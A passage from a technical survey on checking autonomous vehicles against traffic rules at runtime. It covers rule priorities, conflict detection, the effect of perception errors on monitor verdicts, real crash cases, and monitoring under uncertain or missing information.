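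Course x is at least as good as course y if, for every rule r on which x does worse (r(x) > r(y)), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ on which x does better (r′(x) < r′(y)).

Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks ego's lane. Ego can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane marking and pass with plenty of room. The rulebook ranks "don't get stuck" above both "keep clear of obstacles" and "stay in the lane", but does not rank those two against each other. Both ways of passing are therefore better than stopping, but neither is better than the other. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it leaves manufacturers free to decide details that the specification's author doesn't care about. However, a planner that has to choose one path needs a further way to decide between them. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts all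 rules into classes and ranks every class, so two rules have equal priority if they are in the same class, and otherwise one outranks the other.

For the ambulance, the natural ranking puts the emergency rule above the first-come rule. Woodlief and colleagues mention rulebooks as a way to prevent this conflict but leave them to future work. The ranking would not help with their published rules. If ego goes first and the ambulance waits, neither vehicle breaks either rule, so the rulebook ranks that outcome highest. It ranks letting the ambulance go first higher only if the engineer extends the emergency rule to vehicles that arrived before the ambulance. Ego would then break the higher rule by going first, while the ambulance would break only the lower one by doing so.

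A monitor also needs more information to use a rulebook than to check a single rule, because whether a violation was justified depends on what else the driver could have done. Crossing a lane marking is acceptable if the alternative was a collision, but not if there was room to stop. The trace contains only what happened, so the monitor would have to calculate the alternatives.

The strict ranking can produce odd results. If clearance outranks lane keeping and every available path is a little too close to the obstacle, a path with one more centimetre of clearance ranks higher even if ego has to stay out of its lane for 100 metres. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be combined in a weighted sum, which permits such trade-offs, but somebody has to choose the weights.

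Adding a rule can also overturn earlier decisions. Censi and colleagues prove that a new rule preserves all existing preferences if it ranks below every other rule, because it then only breaks ties. They call adding it anywhere else "potentially destructive". A forgotten rule about ambulances, for example, belongs near the top, so the engineer would have to re-examine the preferences set by the rules below it.

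### Who sets the order

When Censi and colleagues wrote their paper, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules to drive in a limited area. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs, while 200 form 19,900. If engineers sort the 200 rules into a dozen groups and rank only the groups, as the paper proposes, they have only 66 pairs of groups to consider.

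Some of these choices are not really technical. In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead of ego, one in each lane, and ego cannot avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, ego swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be ego's fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way there. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers alone, should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate.

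*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 19 rules. These can be ordered in 19! ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways if every rule has its own rank, and in more than 10³⁵ ways if some rules may be left unranked. The researchers therefore sorted the rules into seven ranked groups, from collision avoidance down to passenger comfort. They tested five of the groups on 92 traffic scenarios in which people had compared pairs of possible trajectories. The hand-made ranking matched people's preferences in about 81% of pairs, compared with 82% for a random forest, a statistical model trained on such judgements.

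Accuracy rose to 86% when the researchers chose a separate order for each scenario. Some of this increase was inevitable, because they chose the best of 24 orders using the same judgements they used for scoring. One scenario gives a stronger reason to vary the order. Several pedestrians walk close to the ego vehicle, and the standard ranking favours swerving to keep more distance. Most people preferred the vehicle to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the short distance themselves.

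*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) also concludes that no global order of traffic rules is possible, because priorities depend on the situation. Chang and colleagues give the examples of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above staying on the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes, which should give more weight to keeping its distance. The engineer therefore needs further rules to select the order, and these can conflict too, for example when an ambulance on duty has weak brakes and both adjustments apply.

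Rule definitions also matter. When Chang and colleagues changed how they classified vehicles as ahead, left or right of ego, the preferred trajectory changed in only 23 comparisons, but the rule that decided the comparison changed in 251. An engineer who checked only the preferences would miss most of these rule changes.

### Defeasible and deontic logic

In ordinary logic, a rule with a true condition always produces its conclusion, and two opposite conclusions make a contradiction. In defeasible logic, a rule holds unless something stronger opposes it. Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. The workshop volume edited by Borges and colleagues includes a combination of defeasible and deontic logic for traffic rules, and *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes applying this combination to the overtaking rules of Queensland,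 Australia.

The ambulance case needs three statements:

- If a vehicle arrives second at a stop sign, it must wait.
- If a vehicle has its emergency lights on, it may go.
- The second rule is superior to the first.

Both conditions are true of the ambulance. The superior rule overrides the first-come rule, so the ambulance has no obligation to wait and the monitor reports no violation. Unlike in the first approach, the engineer did not have to edit the first-come rule. The logic also has defeaters, which block a conclusion without establishing the opposite. For example, "If a police officer is directing traffic, the order of arrival does not decide who waits" blocks the first-come rule but leaves open who goes first.

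This resembles the way lawyers treat exceptions. It suits a monitor better than a rulebook does in one respect, because the monitor can determine which duties applied in the actual situation without calculating alternative trajectories. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that early work used deontic logic to represent traffic laws as obligations that a driver may sometimes break with justification.

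The engineer still has to state which rule is superior in each conflict. Suppose another rule requires drivers to stop when a police officer signals them to, and an officer signals the ambulance to stop. If nobody has ranked this rule against the permission for emergency vehicles, the logic derives neither that the ambulance must stop nor that it may continue. This avoids a contradiction, but if the ambulance drives on, a monitor that reports only breaches of established obligations does not report it. A forgotten ranking can therefore lead to a missed violation, which is harder to notice than the false alarm produced by a forgotten exception in the first approach.

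Duties also have to be tied to time, since "must wait" means waiting until some event. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) formalises some of Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules in a deontic logic that also represents time. Intel had expressed these rules as equations of motion, and the formalisation is meant to allow logical reasoning about them.

### What automatic checks can find

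A solver can search for conflicts without running a car or a simulator. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) defines two checks. A rule is "vacuously conflicting" if no possible behaviour can trigger it while satisfying all the rules. A rule is redundant if every behaviour that satisfies the other rules also satisfies it.

The redundancy check could have helped with the published emergency rule. At a junction where every vehicle has a stop sign, the first-come rule already makes a later vehicle wait for an ambulance that is already there. The emergency rule adds something only when the ambulance and the other vehicle arrive in the same scene. An engineer who learned this would probably ask why a rule about emergency vehicles changes so little.

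The first check would not find the conflict in which the ambulance and the fire engine wait for each other. The extended emergency rule passes this check because it can be triggered and satisfied when only one emergency vehicle is present. To find the conflict, the engineer would have to have the solver check scenes with two emergency vehicles.

*A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) takes nine rules for German dual carriageways that Esterle and colleagues had formalised, translates each into a series of drawn traffic situations, and uses a solver to check them for conflicts. The analysis found that the rule to use only the right-hand lane made the lane-change rules inapplicable. Another conflict came from how the translation expressed an exception for acceleration lanes. The paper describes the method as especially good at finding such formalisation errors.

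In the worst case, the nine rules needed 2,304 checks. That equals 9 × 2⁸, the number of ways to combine each rule with any selection of the other eight. Shortcuts reduced the number of checks that reached the solver to 467. If the worst-case count grows in this way, 50 rules would need about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ checks, and the shortcuts would have to remove nearly all of them.

A solver can find more problems if the engineer states what the rules should achieve together. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) gives the example of speed limits, where one requirement is that no case has two different maximum speeds and another is that every case has a maximum speed. If two rules set different maximum speeds for the same case, the engineer can make one the default and let the other override it.

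The same idea works for the stop sign. A single sentence, "Of any two vehicles waiting at the junction, exactly one must let the other go first", rules out every "nobody" and "each waits for the other" in the table above. It does not rule out the published result, in which the ambulance has to wait for the car. That result is complete and free of contradictions, so recognizing that it is wrong requires knowing what ambulances are for.

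### Testing combinations

Testing lets a person see such results. Nobody can review a million combinations of 20 predicates, but eight well-chosen tests can include all four joint values of every pair (both true, both false, and one of each in either order). These tests find any error that depends on just two predicates, provided that the combination in each test is physically possible and somebody knows the correct verdict for it.

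Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss errors that depend on three or more. The stand-off between the ambulance and the fire engine occurs only when the first vehicle has its emergency lights on, the second does too, and both are at the same junction. Twenty predicates have 9,120 combinations of values when taken three at a time, so covering them all takes more tests than covering pairs, but still far fewer than a million.

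Chang and colleagues faced a similar problem with traffic scenarios, because their generator can produce over a million combinations of road users, manoeuvres and positions with up to three other road users. For scenes with two other cars and a pedestrian, they chose 100 of 3,232 possible scenarios by repeatedly adding the one least similar to those already chosen. Every scenario they left out differs from at least one chosen scenario in no more than two of seven features.

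Scenarios that differ in only one feature can still need different verdicts, for example when an ambulance replaces a car. The generator also has only two types of road user, cars and pedestrians, so none of its million combinations contains an ambulance. To cover rarer events, Chang and colleagues built another 27 scenarios from Californian reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles. Collision reports are a good source of combinations that nobody thought of, but they only cover those that have already led to a crash.

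## What errors in the scene description do to the verdict

A test of rule combinations usually takes the scene description as given, including which vehicle is the ambulance. On the road, perception software has to supply these facts. When it gets one wrong, the effect on the verdict depends on how the engineer wrote the rule.

### The same error in different rules

Suppose perception misses a car. "Some car is too close" may then be false when it should be true, and "the lane is clear" may be true when it should be false. The result differs from rule to rule:

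- *Ego must not be too close to any car.* The monitor misses the violation.
- *Ego may change lanes only if the next lane is clear.* The monitor permits a move into the space that the missed car occupies.
- *Ego may cross the centre line only to pass an obstacle.* If the missed car is the obstacle, the monitor finds no reason for the crossing and raises a false alarm.

A ghost object, which perception reports although nothing is there, has the opposite effects. Detectors usually give each object a confidence score, and the most cautious threshold for keeping a detection depends on the rule. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer cars, which makes the rules on following and lane changes safer. But it also reports more ghosts, and a ghost obstacle would make a needless crossing of the centre line count as permitted.

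| Error | Example | Typical effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | the van is absent from the scene description | missed tailgating |
| Ghost object | perception reports a reflection as a car | false tailgating alarm |
| Wrong class | an ambulance appears as a van | the rule on yielding to emergency vehicles doesn't apply |
| Wrong position | a van from the next lane appears in ego's lane | false tailgating alarm |
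| Identity switch | van1 becomes van2 | missed tailgating |
| Flicker | the van vanishes for one frame | late alarm |
| Delay | the van's position is 0.3 seconds old | late alarm if the gap is closing |
| Occlusion | a lorry hides a red light | missed red-light violation |
| Outdated map | roadworks have moved the lanes | false alarms and missed violations |

Position errors matter most near a threshold. Suppose the minimum allowed gap is 10 metres and the measured gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The monitor records a van 11 metres ahead as too close in 16% of frames, but a van 13 metres ahead in only about 0.1%.

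The effect of a delay depends on how fast the gap is changing. If ego is driving at 50 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds makes a stationary car appear 4.2 metres further away than it is, and an oncoming car at the same speed 8.3 metres further away. A van ahead travelling at ego's speed appears at the correct distance.

Flicker and identity switches affect rules about duration most. Woodlief and colleagues ran their monitor on the recorded scenarios at 20 scenes a second, so the version of the tailgating rule with a 2.5-second limit needs 50 consecutive scenes with the same van. If the van is missing from one scene, the count starts again. If the van were missed in 2% of scenes, independently each time, the alarm would come after 4.4 seconds on average instead of 2.5. At 5% it would take 12 seconds, and at 10% more than a minute and a half. Real misses tend to cluster, which leaves longer unbroken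 stretches, so actual delays would probably be shorter.

An identity switch can prevent this rule from reporting a violation. The van is already too close when it first appears under its new label, so the count never starts, just as with a van that perception detects late. Ego could then tailgate it for another ten minutes without a report.

An error caused by an outdated map lasts longer. A van missed in one frame may be detected in the next, but the map stays wrong until somebody updates it, and every car that uses it makes the same mistake at the same place.

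### Small error rates over an hour of driving

A tailgating verdict may require three atoms to be true at once: the van is in ego's lane, it is ahead of ego, and it is too close. If perception detects each with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, it detects all three with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. The monitor would then miss about one violation in seven in any one frame.

The errors are unlikely to be independent here, because all three atoms disappear together when the perception system misses the van. If the errors always coincide, the figure rises to 95%, and if they never coincide, it falls to 85%. Multiplying the probabilities, as is usual, therefore gives a result close to the worst case for a rule of this form.

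False alarms add up quickly because the monitor checks so many frames. At 20 frames a second, it checks 72,000 an hour. If an atom is wrongly true in 0.1% of them and is enough on its own for the monitor to report a violation, the monitor raises 72 false alarms an hour. If ego breaks the rule once an hour, only one alarm in 73 is genuine. These figures cover one atom about one vehicle, and a busy road may have dozens of vehicles nearby.

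A common remedy is to require the atom to be true in several consecutive frames. If errors were independent, requiring two frames would cut the expected number of false alarms from 72 to 0.07 an hour. But whatever confuses a detector in one frame, such as a reflection or an odd shadow, is usually still there a twentieth of a second later. If a wrong atom has an 80% chance of still being wrong in the next frame, the same 72 wrong frames come in about 14 clusters averaging five frames each. Most of these clusters last at least two frames, so they still raise an alarm. The table counts each cluster as one alarm.

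| Consecutive frames required | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, 80% persistence | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 14.4 | none |
| 2 | 0.07 | 11.5 | 0.05 s |
| 5 | practically none | 5.9 | 0.2 s |
| 13 | practically none | 1.0 | 0.6 s |

Reducing false alarms to one an hour takes 13 frames, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 8 metres during the added delay. The 80% is an assumption, and an engineer would have to measure the real figure for each detector and each kind of error.

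In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) treat it as an open research question whether and how guarantees about single components carry over to a whole system. They also point out that training cannot remove all classification errors. Some remain because the correct label is uncertain, for example when two people label the same image differently. People could easily disagree about how to label a woman pushing a bicycle across a road.

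### Three cases from public roads

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she crossed a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Recorded class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
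| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

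The software detected the pedestrian early and tracked her until the crash. However, it predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, and it discarded these whenever it reclassified the object. If a new classification lasted, the software assumed that she was travelling along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside crosswalks.

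To avoid false alarms, the software also suppressed braking for one second after recognising an emergency, so that it could verify the hazard and the human operator had time to take over. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car covered about 19 metres during the delay. Even immediate braking would not have stopped the car in time. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and had to build up to this gradually, so it would have needed to start about 2.1 seconds before impact, when it still recorded a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

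Perception was only one of several failures. The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second suppression. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company replayed the sensor data through a newer version, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version also contained other changes, so we can't tell from the replay how much keeping the earlier positions helped. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time.

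It is much less clear why Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025, after a media report that a robotaxi had not remained stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passings. Waymo identified a software issue that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo updated the software on 17 November and notified the agency of a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

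Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. The district reported one case on 1 December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. In another, on 12 January 2026, the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The NTSB is investigating these cases and had not determined a probable cause when it published preliminary findings in March 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo says that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision and that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers.

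A car that stops for a school bus and then drives past it may have stopped detecting the bus's stop arm. It could also have detected the arm throughout but applied the wrong rule, for example by treating it like an ordinary stop sign, where a driver may go after stopping. A rule-based monitor that read the car's own scene description would catch the violation only if that description still included the arm. Human decisions may also have contributed. A headline in School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, attributes one such incident to human error, but according to the article the investigation is still open.

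Path prediction was also the difficulty in the Cruise collision described earlier, according to the company, although the car had identified the fire truck correctly. Monitors that check predicted trajectories, such as REDriver, depend on the same kind of prediction. A rule about present positions requires less from perception but gives less warning.

None of these accounts establishes that the car had a separate rule-based monitor. The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the Uber car's systems in some detail and mentions no such monitor. The public sources cited here for Waymo and Cruise do not give enough detail to determine whether their cars had one. The cases therefore show which errors occur on real roads, but not how well a monitor works when they occur.

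### Rules that check perception itself

An engineer can also write rules about the output of perception, such as "objects don't vanish from one frame to the next". Ordinary temporal logics handle such rules badly because the number of objects changes between frames. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, introduced in 2018, lets a rule refer to every object in a frame, to its label, class and confidence score, and to the same object in another frame. Spatio-temporal quality logic adds the geometry of bounding boxes, such as their area and overlap. Spatio-temporal perception logic is a related logic.

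*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks such rules while the system runs. In the forward-looking version of its rule for consistent detection, if an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is not near the edge of the image, the same object must appear in the next frame with a confidence above 0.7. The rule exempts objects near the edge because objects often leave the camera's view.

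Balakrishnan and colleagues instead describe the rule as requiring that a confidently detected object was also present in the previous frame. The example of a pedestrian in the middle of the image shows that the direction in time matters.

| Frame | Confidence | Looking forward | Looking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | satisfied | no earlier frame |
| 2 | 0.85 | violated | satisfied |
| 3 | not detected | nothing to check | nothing to check |
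| 4 | 0.88 | not yet decided | violated |

With the forward-looking version of the rule, the monitor can report the violation as soon as frame 3 arrives without the pedestrian. With the backward-looking version, it reports nothing until she reappears in frame 4, and it never reports the violation if perception has lost her for good. Both versions raise a false alarm if a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and out again, and neither can detect an object that perception has missed from the start.

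The Tempe software kept tracking the woman, so a rule against vanishing objects might not have helped. A rule that an object's class must stay the same would have been violated repeatedly, starting at least 4.2 seconds before impact. Its usefulness as an alarm depends on how often labels change in harmless situations, which can't be determined from the published timeline because it covers only the last few seconds of one drive.

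Another PerceMon rule requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%, because larger jumps can make the tracker confuse one object with another. This rule also depends on the set-up. If a box 40 pixels wide moves sideways by 30 pixels between frames, only 25% of its area overlaps the previous box, so a cyclist who crosses quickly in front of a camera with a low frame rate would break the rule.

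The researchers ran the tool in the CARLA simulator with a standard detector and tracker, in scenarios such as a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road. With ten objects, checking either rule took less than a millisecond per frame. Going from five objects to ten multiplied the time by about 39 for the rule on consistent detection, so crowded scenes could still take too long to check. The researchers reported only computing times, not how many perception errors the rules find or how many false alarms they raise. More recent work, published in 2026, applies temporal rules to image embeddings instead of object lists and belongs with the learned predicates discussed later.

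### Comparing the sensors with each other

A car with several sensors can check one against another. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, did this for Apollo, which detects obstacles separately by lidar, camera and radar and then fuses the results. Each of the six possible pairs of outputs gets three tests, which makes 18:

- Do both outputs contain the same number of obstacles in the area that both sensors cover?
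- Are matching obstacles less than 2.5 metres apart?
- Do matching obstacles have the same class?

A failed test shows only that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. To identify the faults, the researchers connect the tests and the possible faults in a diagnostic graph. If the camera output conflicts with both the lidar and radar outputs, but those two match, a camera fault is the simplest explanation. Their best method, a factor graph, learns from examples how likely each fault is, then looks for the most probable combination of faults given all the test results.

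In a driving simulator, the factor graph correctly classified 93.3% of possible faults as present or absent. Its accuracy was 96.7% for faults in the outputs and 83.0% for faults in the modules that produce them. These figures overstate its performance because most faults are absent most of the time, and correctly marking them absent raises the score. Its recall was 67%, so it missed about a third of the faults that were present. On the simpler task of detecting whether anything was wrong at all, a rule that raises an alarm whenever any test fails was 89% accurate, compared with 77% for the factor graph.

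In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but both the lidar and the camera missed it. Because both outputs showed an empty road, every test passed, and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could take into account that an obstacle is unlikely to disappear just because it has left one sensor's view.

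### When the monitor and the planner share their perception

The risk that two sources agree and are both wrong is a much larger problem for a monitor that reads the same scene description as the planner. Suppose perception misses a stationary car in ten of 1,000 encounters. In those ten cases, the planner doesn't brake and the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor can still catch the planner's own mistakes, such as driving through a red light that perception has reported correctly.

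Suppose the monitor has its own perception, which misses 5% of stationary cars. If its errors were independent of the planner's, the monitor would catch nine or ten of the ten cases. But a car that one system misses, perhaps because it is dark and partly hidden, is probably harder than average for the other to detect. If the monitor misses half of these difficult cars, it catches only five of the ten cases. Its usefulness depends on its error rate in the situations where the planner's perception fails, which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

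A monitor can gain some independence from the driving system by using separate software, which is cheaper than adding separate sensors. Toledo and colleagues' monitor uses its own network, UniAD, regardless of which network the driving system uses. This helps if the driving system's network has a weakness that UniAD doesn't share. But glare or fog can affect both networks if they use the same cameras.

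The Tempe crash provides some evidence about separate sensors. The car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted emergency braking system that had its own radar and camera. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The NTSB concluded that doing so without fully replacing its functions removed a layer of safety. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

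This evidence is weaker than it looks. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it omits the perception errors a separate system would make at night. Volvo was also testing its own product. The braking system was designed to avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, but the car was still travelling at almost 44 mph 1.5 seconds before impact.

The case also shows the drawbacks of using two braking systems. Uber and Volvo had considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system takes priority in which situation. A second system also adds false alarms. If each system brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours and either can act alone, the car brakes needlessly about twice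 in that time.

Volvo's system could be fairly simple because it checks little more than whether a collision is imminent. It doesn't have to determine who arrived first at a junction or which lane a traffic light controls. A monitor for right-of-way rules needs almost everything in the scene description, so giving it separate sensing would mean building a second complete perception system.

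## Checking rules when facts are uncertain or missing

A monitor that uses the planner's perception is subject to the same perception errors. But perception software often indicates when it could not determine a fact, such as the colour of a traffic light behind a lorry. SceneFlow treats such a light as not red. Recording its colour as unknown would be more accurate, but the rules would then need a way to handle unknown atoms.

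### A third truth value

The usual method extends "not", "and" and "or" to three truth values:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | unknown | false | unknown |
| false | false | true | false | false |

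An unknown value makes the result unknown only if it could change the result. For example, if A is false, "A and B" is false whether B is true or false.

A household robot might have the rule "never move fast near a person". It breaks the rule if three atoms are true in the same scene: the robot moves fast, an object is near, and the object is a person. In a dark hallway, the robot's camera might detect something that could be a person or a coat stand.

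| Scene | Robot moves fast | Object is near | Object is a person | Rule broken in this scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | unknown | no |
| 2 | true | true | unknown | unknown |
| 3 | false | true | unknown | no |

In scene 1 the object is far away, and in scene 3 the robot has slowed down, so the rule holds in both scenes whatever the object's class. The answer depends on the class only in scene 2.

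This "unknown" differs from the verdict "not yet decided". After scene 1, the verdict on the whole run is "not yet decided" because the robot could still break the rule later. After scene 2, the robot may already have broken it, and later scenes can settle whether it did only if they reveal something about scene 2. A monitor that used one verdict for both cases would give the same output for a robot with a clean record and for one that may have just rushed past a child.

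### Monitoring with imperfect information

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) builds this distinction into the monitor's automata. In its example, a simulated rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste, and one rule forbids it to return to base unless there is gamma radiation. The rover returns because of gamma radiation, but the monitor can't distinguish gamma from alpha and beta radiation, so "gamma" is missing from its record. A standard monitor treats the missing "gamma" as false and reports a violation, although the rover acted correctly.

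The same assumption can also produce a false "satisfied". Another rule requires the rover to find a barrel without a cut at some point and go on to the next one. The monitor can't distinguish a cut from a rust stain, so "cut" is missing too. The standard monitor counts the barrel as undamaged and reports the rule as satisfied, although the barrel had a cut.

Ferrando and Malvone replace each atom with two, such as "gamma is present" and "gamma is absent". If the record contains neither, the fact is unknown. For each rule, they build three automata, which determine whether the run can still end up satisfying the rule, violating it or leaving it undefined. Together these give six possible verdicts. Three are final: satisfied, violated and undefined. The other three are provisional:

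- Any outcome is still possible.
- The monitor can no longer find a violation.
- The monitor can no longer confirm the rule.

The rover's return to base gets the last of these verdicts. The missing reading makes it impossible to confirm that the rover followed the rule, but the rover could still be observed breaking it later. The household robot gets the same verdict after scene 2.

The researchers also prove that if the monitor reaches "satisfied" or "violated" on the incomplete record, it would have reached the same verdict on the complete one. Missing facts can therefore prevent a definite verdict, but they can't make one wrong if the recorded facts are correct.

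The encoding discards some usable information, however. The record gets an entry for the three kinds of radiation only if all three are present or all three are absent. If only gamma radiation is present, there is no entry, even though a detector that reacts to radiation has shown that at least one kind is present. A rule against any radiation would then be undefined. The truth tables have the same weakness. If the camera shows either an adult or a child but can't determine which, "adult or child" evaluates to unknown, although it must be true.

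### Recovering a verdict from known relations

The monitor in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) keeps such connections. It gives each missing value a name and calculates with it, as in algebra. Engineers can add assumptions, which are relations they expect to hold throughout the run.

For the robot in the hallway, this would work as follows:

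1. In scene 2, the monitor writes p for "the object is a person" and stores the result "the robot has broken the rule if p is true".
2. The engineer has added the assumption that an object never changes its class, so p has the same value in every scene.
3. In scene 4, somebody turns on the light and the camera identifies a coat stand. Now p is false, and the doubt about scene 2 is gone. If the camera had identified a person, the monitor would report a violation.

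The result is only as reliable as the assumption and the tracking. If the tracking software confuses the coat stand with a person standing next to it, the monitor reports no violation even though the robot rushed past somebody.

The method also works with numbers. In an example from Kallwies and colleagues, the sum of a processor's last three load readings must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. The monitor updates the sum by adding the newest reading and subtracting the oldest.

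After three readings, a monitor that calculates with ranges has a sum between 10 and 14. Adding 7 gives 17 to 21, and subtracting the missing reading, which is between 1 and 5, gives 12 to 20, so the monitor can't determine whether the sum exceeds 15. The symbolic monitor represents the missing reading as x. Its sum goes from x + 9 to x + 9 + 7 − x = 16, which is a certain violation. The range calculation fails because it treats the x it added and the x it subtracts as if they could be different numbers.

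The symbolic monitor did much better than the range method in a test on a recording of 14 heartbeats. It still gave the correct result when 20% of the measurements were uncertain by up to 20%, while the range method incorrectly detected many beats when only 5% of the measurements were uncertain. After a stretch of missing values, the symbolic monitor recovered once measurements resumed, but the range method never did.

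In a second test, on exhaust data from two real car trips, both methods reached the same final verdicts when readings were imprecise but not missing. When readings were missing, neither could reach a verdict at first. With the added assumption that quantities such as speed and altitude change little from one reading to the next, the symbolic monitor gave the correct answer with up to 4% of readings missing. In both tests, the researchers inserted the gaps themselves, so the monitor always had correct information about which readings were unreliable.

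The stored formulas grow as unknown values accumulate. Kallwies and colleagues prove that a monitor can compress them to a fixed size without losing any verdicts if the rules use only true-or-false values or only linear equations, but that this is impossible in general for rules that mix the two. Many driving rules mix them, since they compare distances with thresholds and combine the results. For these rules, a monitor with fixed memory leaves some cases undecided that it could settle with unlimited memory, but its definite verdicts are still correct. Processing took 25 milliseconds per reading for the exhaust data and 97 for the heartbeats, which is slow for a monitor that must check many rules ten times a second.

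### Errors that nobody has marked

A missing reading leaves a visible gap in the scene description, but when the perception system reports a nonexistent van with high confidence, nothing in the description marks the error. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study what a monitor can still conclude in such cases.

In the noise model, the channel between the sensor and the monitor can repeat a scene, lose one, swap two neighbouring scenes, or corrupt one. A corrupted scene may contain anything. The engineer specifies which of these errors can occur and, where necessary, how many, but the model does not use probabilities.

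The main practical result is that if the channel corrupts at most l scenes and the monitor receives at least k + l scenes in which some condition is true, the condition really was true in at least k scenes. Ferguson and colleagues prove that no less demanding test of the received scenes gives the same certainty. For example, if at most three scenes are corrupt, then to establish that ego really was too close at least once, the monitor must receive at least four scenes in which ego is too close.

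The limit l applies to the whole recording, so a longer drive needs a larger limit. In the earlier example, a monitor running at 20 frames a second had 72 wrong frames an hour. If an engineer could guarantee that the error rate never exceeds this, the monitor would have to report tailgating in 73 frames (3.7 seconds) of an hour's drive to prove that ego was too close in at least one frame. For a ten-hour drive, it would need 36 seconds. If the monitor reports no tailgating in an hour, that proves only that ego was too close in at most 72 frames.

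A second channel that fails in a different way can help. Suppose one channel may swap two neighbouring readings and the other may corrupt one reading. If both deliver "green, amber, red" for a traffic light, the first two readings are certainly correct.

Ferguson and colleagues also prove that a rule is immune to corruption only if its verdict never varies, such as a rule that nothing can break. A monitor therefore needs a limit on the number of errors, or some other evidence, to check any useful rule. Their logic has no variables for entities, so it can't express "the same van in both scenes". They report no implementation or experiment, and existing monitors can't run the logic's formulas directly, except for the counting test, which ordinary temporal logic can express. So far, the framework has been more useful for checking theory than for monitoring, and they correct several false claims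 in a 2021 study of unreliable channels.

### Probabilities on atoms

Planning for the worst case can be too cautious when errors are rare. The alternative is to give each atom a probability, such as 5% for "the object in the hallway is a person". The monitor then has to combine these numbers into a probability that the robot has broken the rule.

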